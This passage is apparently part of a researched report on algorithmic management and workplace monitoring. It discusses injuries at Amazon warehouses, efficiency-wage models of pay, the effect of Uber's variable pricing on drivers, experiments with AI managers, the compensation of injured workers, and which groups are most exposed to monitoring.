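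In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) used the survey to compare countries. They linked this software to worse job quality almost exclusively in central and eastern member states, while the links in western ones were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labour market institutions, which would include unions and legal protections. That is plausible, but the two halves of Europe also differ in what their factories and warehouses do and in how well they pay. Whatever the explanation, the result counts against the idea that this software harms workers wherever firms install it.

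The evidence on mental health is weaker than the evidence on back strain. OSHA records can't settle the question, because illnesses of every kind make up less than 3% of Amazon's cases, and the main ones are conditions such as heat illness and skin disease. A review by PEROSH, a network of European workplace-safety institutes, gives a reason to expect harm. Standard theories of work stress hold that people suffer when a job demands a lot and gives them little control or support, and pace-setting software can raise the demands while taking away control. The review lists heavier workloads, lost autonomy and social isolation among the main risks, but also says such systems could improve engagement and well-being.

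Most of the direct evidence comes from surveys in which workers report stress, including AIM-WORK and the Nordic union survey by FEPS. Several Amazon workers told Senate staff that they were afraid to go to the toilet, and others kept a timer or a notebook to defend themselves against accusations of idleness. Neither the surveys nor these accounts measure diagnosed depression or burnout, or show how the same people would have fared without the software.

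### Is it the software?

Heavy work alone cannot explain Amazon's injury record, because other warehouses also do heavy work and have far fewer serious injuries. But the gap cannot be attributed to software alone either. Most US firms now use some algorithmic management, so Amazon's competitors probably do too. Amazon also differs from them in its robots, the size of its buildings and its promises of same-day delivery.

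The effects of robots are the hardest to separate from those of the software. When robots bring shelves to pickers, the pickers no longer rest their arms while walking, and a target of 300 or 400 items an hour becomes possible. A third internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team in 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites, and weak or no correlation at several other types of site. An Amazon witness called the study unreliable because it ignored factors such as how long people had worked there. Amazon argues that its newer robots prevent strain by lifting and moving heavy loads. That may be true of those robots, but it may not apply to the ones that bring shelves.

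Injuries also rise in busy periods. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its 2024 Prime Day sale, about a third more than the 770 of the week before. These are counts, which would rise with more workers and longer hours even if the risk per hour stayed the same. But the Strategic Organizing Center reports that the Senate committee also saw internal documents in which injury *rates* peaked in such weeks. It also reports that Amazon had filled only 71% of the jobs it needed for Prime Day in 2021. Understaffing would hurt workers in any warehouse, but software that ranks them against each other does nothing to relieve the strain.

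Amazon's general defence is that speed can't be causing injuries, because its injury rate has fallen while deliveries have become faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast pickers work, and the argument doesn't show whether picking more items per hour injures them.

The best evidence on management still comes from the spring of 2020. Amazon stopped monitoring rates in early March, allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May, and suspended warnings for slowness from mid-March until October. Injuries fell to record lows, then the rate rose from 6.6 to 7.9 in 2021, the first full year after the warnings came back, as one would expect if pressure causes injuries. However, the pandemic changed almost everything else about the work at the same time, and the new policies seem to have applied across the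 whole network, leaving no unchanged sites for comparison. Managers also issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety while those for slowness were on hold, so some of the pressure evidently comes from people, regardless of the software.

Several designs could separate these causes. The simplest would compare workers on either side of the software's cutoff for warnings. A worker just inside the slowest 5% and one just outside it have almost the same speed, but only the first is due a warning. If those just inside get hurt more often in the following weeks, the warning is probably the reason, because pain that slows people down would affect both groups about equally. This comparison would measure the effect of receiving a warning, but not the effect of everyone hurrying for fear of one.

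To isolate the effect of pace on workers' health, Amazon could randomly choose which sites leave a gap between robot-carried shelves, as the cancelled pilot might have done, while keeping robots, targets and managers the same. Outsiders could also compare the change in injury rates after some states made warehouses disclose their quotas with the change in other states.

The size such a trial needs depends on how much slowing down reduces injuries. Suppose six in 100 workers get injured in a normal year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% cut, as promised in Elderwand, a trial would need about 6,100 workers in each group for a year, and somewhat more if it randomised whole sites. Detecting a 4% cut, which Elderwand's other estimate implies, would take about 150,000 in each group, and the two groups together would make up nearly half of Amazon's US warehouse and delivery staff. A small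 pilot that finds no effect therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit, though a 4% cut across all these sites would have spared about 1,600 people an injury in 2024. Researchers should also ask workers in confidence about pain and stress, so that the results do not depend on what a company clinic decides to record.

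## Do these systems lower workers' pay?

In the efficiency-wage model, which economists built decades before warehouses had tracking software, a firm that can watch everyone has less reason to pay extra. Software can also affect pay more directly, by calculating a separate price for each job or by deducting minutes from a worker's hours. Researchers have modelled these effects much more than they have measured them, and the best data on pay come from ride-hailing drivers, not from warehouse or office staff.

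### The wage that keeps people working

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) describes firms that cannot observe effort all the time. Each worker either works properly or slacks off, and the firm fires anyone it catches slacking. A worker who could start an identical job the next day would have no reason to fear being fired. One firm can deter slacking by paying more than the others. When every firm raises pay, firms hire fewer people, and the prospect of unemployment becomes the deterrent. Economists call the higher pay an efficiency wage.

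The lowest wage that keeps up effort is:

w = u + e + (r + s)e/q

Here u is the yearly value to the worker of being out of work, including his chance of finding another job, and e is what the effort costs him, in dollars a year. The rate r is how fast he discounts the future, q is the rate at which the firm catches slackers, and s is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons.

The last term comes from the worker's choice of whether to slack. Slacking saves him e a year but adds a yearly risk q of losing the job. He keeps working only if the job is worth at least e/q more to him than unemployment. To make it worth that much more, the firm has to pay a yearly premium of (r + s) times e/q, because he discounts later years and may lose the job even if he doesn't slack.

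Suppose that u is $25,000, e is $5,000 and r + s is 0.5. If q is 0.5, a slacker lasts two years on average before the firm notices. To keep the worker from slacking, the job must be worth $10,000 more to him than being out of work. That takes a premium of $5,000 a year, so the wage is $35,000. The firm then installs software that raises q to 2, and a slacker lasts six months on average. The job now needs to be worth $2,500 more than being out of work, so the premium falls to $1,250 and the wage to $31,250. The worker puts in the same effort for $3,750 a year less, and the firm gains that amount minus the cost of the software. He has no reason to quit, because he is still $1,250 a year better off than he would be out of work.

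### More jobs at lower wages

Defenders of monitoring can reply that cheaper labour means more jobs, and in the model it does. *Efficiency Wages*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Acemoglu, 2024), lists poor monitoring among the causes of high unemployment. In the model, unemployed people would gladly work for less than the going wage, but firms won't hire them for less because they would then have too little to lose by slacking. Better monitoring lets firms hire some of them.

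Whether this makes up for the lower wage depends on how many jobs appear. If only one firm installs the software, u stays the same, but if every firm does, u also falls because the jobs an unemployed person hopes to find now pay less. In a depressed town where finding a job takes a year on average and a year with no prospect of work is worth $15,000, u is $25,000, as in the example.

| Situation | Value of being out of work | Cost of effort | Premium | Lowest wage |
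|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | $25,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| One firm installs it | $25,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $31,250 |
| Every firm installs it, and jobs are no easier to find | $17,500 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $23,750 |
| Every firm installs it, and finding a job takes six months | $20,000 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $26,250 |

With these numbers, unemployed people gain overall only if the average job search falls from a year to less than three months. The reply is therefore sound in principle, but it would require many new jobs.

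Shapiro and Stiglitz also show that more jobs do not always benefit the economy. When firms choose how closely to monitor, and each extra worker adds the same output, firms monitor more closely and employ more workers than is efficient. Taxing monitoring and returning the proceeds to firms would then make people better off overall.

### What the model leaves out

The example holds effort fixed, but a firm that can monitor cheaply may also demand more work. *Monitoring and Pay* (Allgulin and Ellingsen, 2002) shows that pay can then rise or fall. The firm can get any given level of effort for less pay, but it usually wants more effort, which requires more pay. Suppose the firm with the software also raises the required effort until it costs the worker $8,000 a year. The lowest wage becomes $25,000 + $8,000 + $2,000 = $35,000, the same as before the software, but the extra effort leaves him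 $3,000 a year worse off. An unchanged wage is therefore weak evidence that monitoring has not harmed workers.

The model also assumes that firms never fire a diligent worker by mistake. If the software wrongly fires about one diligent worker in ten each year, the job is less secure and hard work does less to protect it, so the firm has to pay more. But the required wage rises only from $31,250 to about $31,580, so an employer has little financial reason to correct such errors unless replacing people is expensive.

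Workers may also dislike close supervision. VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring* summarises a field experiment in China in which closer monitoring improved performance but made more workers quit, and replacing them cost the firm more than it gained. Signing bonuses were a cost-effective way to keep workers and raise their effort. A firm whose monitoring makes workers quit may therefore have to raise pay to keep them.

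Older evidence fits the idea that firms can pay less when they monitor workers more closely, but doesn't prove it. Acemoglu describes a 1991 study by Krueger, which found that company-owned fast-food restaurants paid more than franchises. Supervision is probably looser in company-owned restaurants, since a salaried manager has less at stake than an owner. Also in 1991, Cappelli and Chauvin compared the plants of a carmaker that paid the same wage everywhere, and found fewer disciplinary dismissals where that wage was further above local pay. However, better-paid jobs may attract better workers, and neither study involved software.

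Acemoglu also cites surveys in which firms say they avoid cutting wages because workers would put in less effort. If so, monitoring would mostly lead to lower starting pay and smaller raises over several years, which are much harder to trace to the software than a pay cut.

### Labour's share of income

Pay can also lag behind the rest of the economy even if it doesn't fall. In *Worker Surveillance Capital, Labour Share and Productivity*, Askenazy (2020) models a firm that divides a fixed amount of capital between productive equipment and surveillance. The firm can get workers to put in effort by paying them more or by watching them more closely, and surveillance works better as technology improves.

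Below a certain level of technology, surveillance isn't worth buying. Wages, output and profits grow at the same rate, and labour's share of income, the part paid to workers, stays flat. Above that level, the firm keeps moving capital from equipment to surveillance and relies less on pay to motivate people, so labour's share falls. The firm's output grows more slowly because it has less equipment, but its profits grow faster than before.

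In Askenazy's simulation, technology improves by 2.5% a year and labour's share starts at 60%. Ten years after the firm starts buying surveillance, the share is 54% and productivity growth has halved to about 1.3% a year. Wages rise ever more slowly during that decade and start to fall in the twelfth year. After 22 years, workers begin to refuse jobs that pay too little for the strain, so the firm has to put capital back into equipment. Wages then recover if workers insist on pay in proportion to strain. If they insist only on a minimum wage, productivity recovers but labour's share keeps falling. The summary of the published version, *Worker surveillance capital, labour share and productivity* (2022), mentions only a recovery in productivity.

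The simulation resembles what happened in the United States, where labour's share averaged 61.7% from 1992 to 2002 and 56.5% from 2010 to 2019. The resemblance is weak support for the model, because Askenazy chose the numbers in it and did not test it on firm data. Globalisation, the growing power of a few dominant companies and weaker worker bargaining could explain the same decline. The model predicts that firms that spend more on surveillance should have higher profits but no higher productivity, which is unusual and which researchers could test.

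### Uber's drivers before and after variable pricing

Ride-hailing companies use algorithms to set pay directly. Uber used to base fares in Britain on time and distance and keep a fixed commission, 20% at first and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing variable pricing, first in London. Its software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers cannot see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

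Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got around this problem in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law. Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers, helped 258 drivers obtain their own records from Uber, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| Measure | Year before variable pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in and available, after inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
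| Pay per hour driving to or carrying a passenger, after inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Pay per hour logged in, 114 drivers who worked throughout | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's cut, mean | 25% (fixed) | 25% |
| Uber's cut, median | 25% (fixed) | 29% |

Pay per hour logged in fell by 14%, but pay per hour with a job fell by only 3%, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. These figures imply that drivers had a job for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay per hour logged in would have fallen by roughly 70p instead of £3.14. Drivers blamed the longer waits on a wave of new recruits. The waits may therefore have more to do with recruitment than with pricing, but Uber has little reason to limit the number of drivers because it doesn't pay them for waiting.

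The figures for Uber's cut differ because, as Binns and colleagues found, Uber takes a larger percentage of more expensive fares. If it kept 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £30 fare, its average cut per trip would be 25%, but it would keep £12 of the £40 total, or 30%. Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip. The earlier figure covers 2020 to early 2022, which includes the pandemic, and Binns and colleagues mention no adjustment for inflation here, so some of the 38% rise may reflect the pandemic or inflation.

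Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues say this group lost more than the average for all drivers, but the group's 8% fall is smaller than the 14% in their other figures. They may not have adjusted the group's pay for inflation.

The study is good evidence that these drivers earned less per hour, but it cannot show that variable pricing was the cause. It has no comparison group, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed in the same period. Drivers who sign up with a campaign group may also have had worse experiences than most of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. The hourly figures leave out fuel, insurance and repairs, so drivers' true earnings were lower in both years.

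### Different pay for the same trip

Uber replied to reports that its share was as high as 47% by saying that its weekly average was lower and had been stable for years. The unchanged mean of 25% supports this. Uber's calculation also subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees from its share. More broadly, Uber argues that drivers are free to choose, because they set their own hours and see the price of a trip before accepting or declining it. Someone who drives for two hours while the children are at school may value that freedom more than a predictable wage. A price that varies with demand can also attract drivers to places where passengers are waiting.

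The legal scholar Veena Dubal objects that companies use data on each worker's behaviour to pay people different amounts for broadly the same work, which breaks with the norm of equal pay for equal work. Workers cannot predict a day's earnings, and working harder does not reliably raise them, which she compares to gambling in a casino. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* similarly argues that pay must at least be predictable and open to scrutiny if hard work is to lead to fair pay. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, describes variable pay as "continually probing what rates workers will accept".

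In a simple example, three drivers would accept the same kind of trip for £8, £10 and £12, and each trip is worth £13 to the company before it pays the driver. If the company has to offer everyone the same price, it makes the most money at £10, when two drivers work and it keeps £6. If it knows the lowest price each driver will accept, it pays £8, £10 and £12, all three work, and it keeps £9. One more driver gets a trip, as defenders of flexible pricing would expect. But the driver who would accept the least, and who may well need the money most, earns £2 less, and the company takes the whole gain.

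Nobody outside Uber can say how far it tailors pay to individual drivers. Its chief executive told investors that the company was working on offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. That suggests some tailoring, but the direct test would be to compare offers made to two drivers for the same trip at the same moment, which Binns and colleagues did not observe. Drivers who gained and drivers who lost had similar earnings before the change, and similar hours and experience. Those who gained or held steady accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, so the data give no sign that drivers gained by turning down more trips.

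A statistical model based on trips from 2022 failed completely to predict pay in 2023, but one based on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay about as well as such models had before the change. So drivers may be able to learn the new pattern in time, though the model used more than 60 facts about each trip and a driver has to judge from a few.

Ordinary employers mostly pay by the hour, and software can lower their workers' pay by reducing the number of paid hours. OnLabor's *How Surveillance Capitalism Disempowers the Working Class* gives the example of programs that deduct breaks automatically, even when workers could not take them. At $20 an hour, a half-hour deduction on each of 250 shifts would cost a worker $2,500 a year. OnLabor adds that firms can use detailed records of quiet periods to schedule shorter shifts, so workers take home less at the same hourly wage.

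### Lower pay from an AI manager

Employers avoid cutting pay partly because they expect workers to resent it, but workers may resent a machine less than a person. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, by Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, tested this with 382 players of the video game Minecraft. Each made three ten-minute attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

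Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI that applied human-written rules paid 18 cents. Yet the players managed by this AI felt no less fairly treated, and the researchers detected no loss of motivation. Under human managers, players who were rated lower than they had rated themselves felt clearly less fairly treated. This link was weaker under this AI, but it was strong again when human managers gave the ratings after seeing the AI's recommendations. Dong and colleagues conclude that people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine, and they warn of "silent exploitation".

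The experiment supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, for several reasons:

- Nobody's pay went down. The researchers compared groups that never knew what the others earned, and a worker who has just lost 40% of her wage would probably react differently.
- The amounts were tiny. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, so the AI's lower ratings reduced a player's total payment by only about 4%.
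- The human managers were generous. They rated 46% of attempts as advanced, while only 31% of players described themselves that way. However, the AI paid about a third less than the players' own ratings would have earned them.
- The data cannot rule out a modest loss of motivation. A harsher AI, which paid 11 cents a round, did reduce fairness and motivation, and the range of plausible effects for the milder AI includes a drop of the same size.
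- Motivation here means players' answers to four questions over about 40 minutes, and they could not talk to one another or organise.

Other experiments have had mixed results, which is another reason not to generalise. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one on an online labour platform where people performed equally well under AI and human managers, although many disapproved in a survey of replacing human managers with AI. Dong and colleagues cite others in which AI management reduced motivation. Workers' tolerance of an AI manager seems to depend partly on how harsh it is, so an employer could not count on using one to cut pay without workers putting in less effort.

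### Recorded work as a bargaining chip

Monitoring also produces records of how people do their jobs, which firms can use to train AI. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary draft, argues that this can lower wages even if nobody loses a job. Suppose that a call-centre agent produces $100,000 a year, has no other job to go to, and splits any gain from employment equally with the firm. If the post would produce nothing without the agent, each side gets $50,000. The firm then uses recorded calls to train an AI that could produce $60,000 without the agent. Employing the agent now adds only $40,000, so the agent gets $20,000 for the same work and the firm gets $80,000.

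Workers who expect this have a reason to withhold what they know. In the model, this can reduce output so much that the firm is also worse off and would gain by promising not to train AI on the records. In a survey experiment with 1,039 US workers, Cullen and colleagues showed everyone a video about what AI can do at work and told half of them that employers can train it on monitoring data. The workers who were told this were less willing than the others to document their work or accept more monitoring, and 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individuals. The survey measured stated intentions and did not track wages.

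About 70% of the informed workers wanted the right to sell their own work data. In the model, that right can hurt them. If ten agents know much the same things, any one agent's records add almost nothing once the firm has the other nine, so it can pay each agent very little. The resulting AI then weakens all ten agents' position in the next wage negotiation. If the agents own the data together, the firm must reach a deal with the group or get no data, and both sides end up better off than without AI. That result assumes the group has no internal conflicts, which is optimistic when the best agents' records are worth far more than everyone else's.

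## Who bears the costs, and are they compensated?

Lower pay is only one way these systems shift costs from a firm to other people. When a warehouse picker hurts his back, Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people, may pay the hospital. A crude hiring filter can wrongly reject a claims clerk without her or the insurer ever finding out. The table shows what each group can gain and lose, and whether anything compensates for the loss.

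| Group | Possible gain | Possible loss | What makes up for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | A quicker or fairer assessment | A job they could have done | Usually nothing |
| Current workers | Fewer wasted steps, more jobs | Rest, autonomy, pay | Higher pay, if the employer has to offer it |
| Injured workers and their families | Same as other workers | Health, earnings, work they did at home | Insurance, for part of it |
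| Taxpayers | More tax from higher profits | Health and disability benefits for injured workers | Nothing directly |
| Customers | Lower prices, faster delivery | Hurried service | The lower prices |
| Shareholders | Higher profits | Turnover, lawsuits, useless software | The profits |
| Software vendors | Fees | Clients or lawsuits, if the product fails | The fees |

### Does higher pay make up for worse conditions?

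The idea that markets already compensate people for bad jobs goes back at least to Adam Smith in 1776. Suppose two warehouses in a town both pay $20 an hour, and one installs software that makes the work more tiring. A typical picker would want another $2 an hour to accept this, so pickers leave for the other warehouse until the first one pays $22. The extra $2 is called a compensating wage difference. The pickers who stay are no worse off, and the firm will keep the software only if it gains more than $2 an hour per picker from it. People who don't mind a fast pace will also tend to move there, so the firm may not need to pay the full $2. If the market works like this, a ban on the software would hurt both the firm and the pickers who preferred faster work at higher pay.

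Economists have mostly looked for this extra pay in jobs with a higher risk of death. If 10,000 workers each earn an extra $1,000 a year in a job that kills one more of them every year, together they accept $10 million for that added risk, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (2023) calls such wage differences the "most enduring measure" of how people make decisions about their own safety, and applies the method to injuries as well as deaths.

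The evidence that workers are paid more for worse jobs has always been mixed. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes a 1980 review by Brown, who found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes credibility problems that have persisted since. When researchers compare different workers' jobs, dangerous jobs can seem to pay no extra because more skilled people tend to get safer, better-paid jobs. Following the same people as they change jobs solves that problem but creates another, since people usually move when they get an offer that is better overall.

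Sullivan and To (2013), in *Job Dispersion and Compensating Wage Differentials*, argue that a bias of this kind explains the weak results. Suppose a picker earns $18 an hour in a risky job and would give up $2 an hour to be safe. He then takes a safe job at $19. The data show him gaining both safety and $1, as if safety were worth nothing to him. This argument explains how workers could value safety despite the weak results, but it does not show that the market pays them for danger. Whoever takes his old job at $18 has worse conditions and lower pay than he now does.

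Critics also object to how these studies measure risk. *Risk without reward*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning US think tank, points out that researchers usually assign each worker the average fatal accident rate for their industry and occupation. This treats pickers at Amazon and Walmart as equally at risk, although *The Injury Crisis in U.S. Warehouses* (2024), from the workers' rights group NELP, found that Amazon's warehouses reported almost three times Walmart's injury rate in 2023. Fatal accident rates are also a poor measure of strained shoulders and stress, which pace-setting software is more likely to cause. Economists and statisticians still disagree about the whole approach. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, sides with the critics but acknowledges that they may be wrong.

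The evidence is clearer on how much extra pay workers would want in return for monitoring. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* reports experiments in which people wanted another $1.80 an hour on one online work platform and $1.60 on another, or about 38% and 29% of their average wages. In *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, Lewis (2023) asked current and former clients of a Massachusetts job centre to choose between hypothetical jobs. They treated extensive digital surveillance as equivalent to a 16% pay cut, which would be $3.20 an hour for a picker on $20.

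There is little sign that employers pay workers the extra money they would want in exchange for being monitored. Efficiency-wage theory predicts that closely monitored workers earn less, and an older comparison of fast-food restaurants fits that prediction. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, surveyed 1,273 US workers and found that monitoring was about equally common at every level of pay. That would be surprising if monitored jobs paid much more, though the survey did not compare similar workers in similar jobs.

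### Why the extra pay may never arrive

Extra pay for bad conditions is most common when everyone can see the conditions. In 13 EU countries, shift workers get a premium of 5% to 16% of gross wages, and applicants can see that a job involves night shifts before they accept it. A productivity target is much easier to hide. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, one worker learned only from colleagues who had already been disciplined that he had to stay at 85% productivity or risk removal from his project. Some managers kept quiet to avoid making workers anxious, which made workers more anxious and suspicious.

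An applicant cannot ask for another $2 an hour to make up for a target that nobody has told her about. She can leave once she finds out on the job. In the Chinese field experiment reported in *Money or Monitoring* (2025), more new hires at a carmaker left when the firm watched them more closely. But quitting corrects the wage only if the replacement knows about the conditions that made the last worker leave. NELP cites an estimate that Amazon's turnover is 150% a year, equivalent to replacing its whole workforce every eight months. Defenders can fairly say that Amazon's conditions are well known, so its applicants probably know more than most.

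In the gig-work experiments, telling people about the monitoring policy made them more willing to accept light monitoring but not intensive monitoring. A firm that monitors its workers intensively may therefore have little reason to disclose it.

Even workers who know exactly what the job is like may be unable to get higher pay for it if their employer has monopsony power, the ability to pay less or demand more because workers cannot easily move to another job. In the two-warehouse example, suppose moving would cost a picker the equivalent of $3 an hour, through a longer commute, lost seniority and a few weeks without pay. If the first warehouse installs software that makes the work $2 an hour worse and keeps the wage at $20, he will stay. The warehouse has to raise pay only when the harm exceeds the cost of leaving.

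An employer's power to make jobs harder without paying more depends on how many other offers each worker has. Amazon's dominance of very large warehouses does not prove that it has this power, since a picker can also work in a shop or a smaller warehouse nearby. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, cites research in which algorithmic monitoring worked especially well on people who were not used to stable employment and had few other options. Hiring software can make this worse. Someone rejected at four firms by the same vendor's software has fewer offers and will accept a harder job without extra pay.

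*The Inequalities of Workplace Surveillance*, an opinion essay in The Nation, argues that workers struggle to bargain for higher wages when the firm has detailed records of their work that they cannot see.

*Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, by Stanton and Thomas, provides a counterexample. It found that freelancers kept a substantial share of the gains from each job, even though far more people were looking for work than there were jobs, because clients find it hard to search and freelancers differ from one another. Warehouse software weakens workers' position because a firm that knows a picker mainly by his items per hour can easily replace him with another who works at the same rate.

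### Who pays for an injury?

US employers generally have to buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured workers' medical bills and part of their lost wages. The Congressional Research Service (2016) describes it as a bargain in which workers get benefits without having to prove fault and give up the right to sue their employer. States set the terms, with no federal minimum. Texas even lets employers opt out, although those that do can be sued (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

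In practice the insurance covers about a fifth of the cost. Work injuries and illnesses cost the United States $250 billion in 2007, according to the Department of Labor's *Half of Workplace Injury and Illness Costs Are Borne by Injured Workers* (2015).

| Who paid | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Injured workers and their families | 50% | $125 billion |
| Workers' compensation | 21% | $52 billion |
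| Private health insurance | 13% | $32 billion |
| Federal government | 11% | $28 billion |
| State and local government | 5% | $12 billion |

Most of the gap comes from lost earnings. The trade publication WorkCompCentral splits the total into $67 billion of medical costs and $183 billion of lost productivity. In *Workers' compensation benefits and shifting costs for occupational injury and illness*, Leigh and Marcin (2012) estimated that workers' compensation paid $29.8 billion in medical benefits and $21.9 billion for lost wages. It covered about 44% of the medical costs and 12% of the lost productivity. The 12% slightly understates its coverage of lost wages, because lost productivity includes work at home, such as childcare, which the insurance was never meant to replace.

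These figures are old and cover every industry, so they cannot show how much of the cost comes from software. But newer evidence suggests that workers' compensation still misses many injuries. *Medicare Enrollee Costs for Work-Related Injuries* (2025) studied 13,039 people aged 65 or over who were injured at work, using claims from 2016 to 2019. Workers' compensation covered at least one claim for only 16% of them. Those patients paid an average of $447 out of pocket over 90 days, compared with $778 for the others.

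Taxpayers pay for some work injuries through Medicare, Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and disability benefits. Leigh and Marcin estimate that workers' compensation left $12.6 billion in medical bills to Medicare and Medicaid. Construction Citizen's *Workers comp fails injured workers, Labor Dept. says* reports a Labor Department estimate that work injuries add $12 billion a year to the cost of federal disability insurance. That estimate is less certain because the department extrapolated it from a study in New Mexico.

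This affects how much a firm will spend on preventing injuries. Suppose a slower pace would cost a warehouse $30,000 a year in lost output and prevent one injury that costs $100,000 in total. At the average share, workers' compensation would pay $21,000 of that. Even if the firm's premiums fell by the whole amount, it would lose $9,000 by slowing down, while society as a whole would gain $70,000. Firms also pay to replace injured staff, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

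Amazon's delivery drivers work for separate companies, which it calls delivery service partners. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* argues that contracting out in this way lets Amazon monitor the drivers in detail while avoiding direct responsibility for their pay and conditions.

### The applicant who never finds out

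An injured picker knows he is hurt. His employer has to record the injury if it is serious enough, and he can claim benefits without proving that anyone did wrong. A claims clerk whom a filter rejects over an eight-month gap in her work history gets a standard email or no reply, so she cannot tell whether she lost to a better candidate or a software setting screened her out. Higher pay cannot compensate her because the employer did not hire her, and no insurance covers a mistaken rejection.

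The insurer doesn't know about the mistake either, because it only sees how the people it hired perform. Its loss is also small, since with thousands of applicants it can fill the job with someone nearly as good. The person hired instead gains what she lost, so the harm to applicants as a whole is much smaller than the harm to her. But neither that person nor the firm that saved money on recruiters compensates her.

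The vendor has even less reason to look for such errors. Its client complains about bad hires and too many CVs, but nobody complains about good applicants left off the shortlist. US courts can award money to victims of discrimination, but an applicant first has to suspect discrimination, and someone rejected by a crude but neutral rule will usually have no claim.

### Who works under these systems?

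In the American Job Quality Survey of early 2025, 42% of employees said their employer used technology to monitor their performance at least a little, and another 17% were not sure (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, 2026). Other surveys show how much exposure differs between groups. Varghese Mac, Yelin and colleagues, in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, asked Californians in 2022 and 2023 whether their employer tracked how fast they worked. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) uses the AIM-WORK survey for the EU.

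| Survey | What counted | Higher exposure | Lower exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez, US | Any electronic monitoring | Black 82%, Hispanic 73% | White 65% |
| Hertel-Fernandez, US | Software sets the schedule | Black 52%, Hispanic 46% | White 30% |
| Varghese Mac and colleagues, California | Employer tracks work speed | Manual and skilled trades 53% | Managers, scientists, lawyers and similar 28% |
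| Varghese Mac and colleagues, California | Employer tracks work speed | App-based work 59% | Permanent full-time day jobs 27% |
| Joint Research Centre, EU | Software assigns tasks | Poland 40% | EU average 21% |

The two American surveys report different class patterns, but both can be right because they measure different things. Hertel-Fernandez's national survey found little difference by education or pay, but it counts workers such as a lawyer whose firm logs her laptop use. The California survey found that people with no more than a high-school education were about twice as likely as those with graduate degrees to have their speed tracked, which probably doesn't happen to that lawyer. Hertel-Fernandez also found that monitoring meant to discipline workers was strongly linked to worse health, while monitoring meant to support them had no apparent link. Almost everyone may work under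 some monitoring software, but the harmful kinds fall more on people in manual and insecure jobs.

The racial gaps in the United States mostly reflect which jobs people hold, according to Hertel-Fernandez. *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance* (2025), by the British think tank IPPR, suggests the same for the UK, but it infers the risk from job types instead of measuring it. In California, workers aged 18 to 24 were more than two and a half times as likely as the oldest workers to have their speed tracked.

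Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) found that algorithmic management is most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and less common among both managers and workers in elementary occupations such as cleaning. Its use in Europe therefore doesn't simply rise as pay falls. The report also found that software sets the hours of 10% of EU employees, while the Joint Research Centre puts the figure at 24% of workers, so the estimate evidently depends heavily on how the question is worded.

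Unions could win protections that individual workers can't. Of 1,634 US union members surveyed in early 2025, 38% said their contract had at least one provision on these tools, but those contracts were not concentrated in the sectors where workers report the most monitoring.

### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

The picker whose pace rises from 100 to 110 items an hour earns the firm another $3 an hour. If competition forces the firm to pass all of that on to customers, each item becomes 2.7 cents cheaper, and a customer who orders 50 items a year saves $1.36. In a 2,000-hour year the picker handles enough items for 4,400 such customers, who together save about $6,000. If he would have wanted another $2 an hour to work faster, the new pace leaves him worse off by the equivalent of $4,000 a year, a tenth of his pay. The customers gain more than he loses, so the firm could pay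 him the $4,000 and still cut its prices. If it doesn't, he bears the whole loss while each customer saves $1.36.

Defenders can reply that the worker is a customer too, and that small savings on everything he buys add up. This reply is strong if everyone takes turns at winning and losing, but weaker if the same people lose each time, as the surveys suggest. Customers can also lose when software hurries the people who serve them. The Nation describes Florida nurses who wear tracking tags and have to choose between looking at the patient and the clock.

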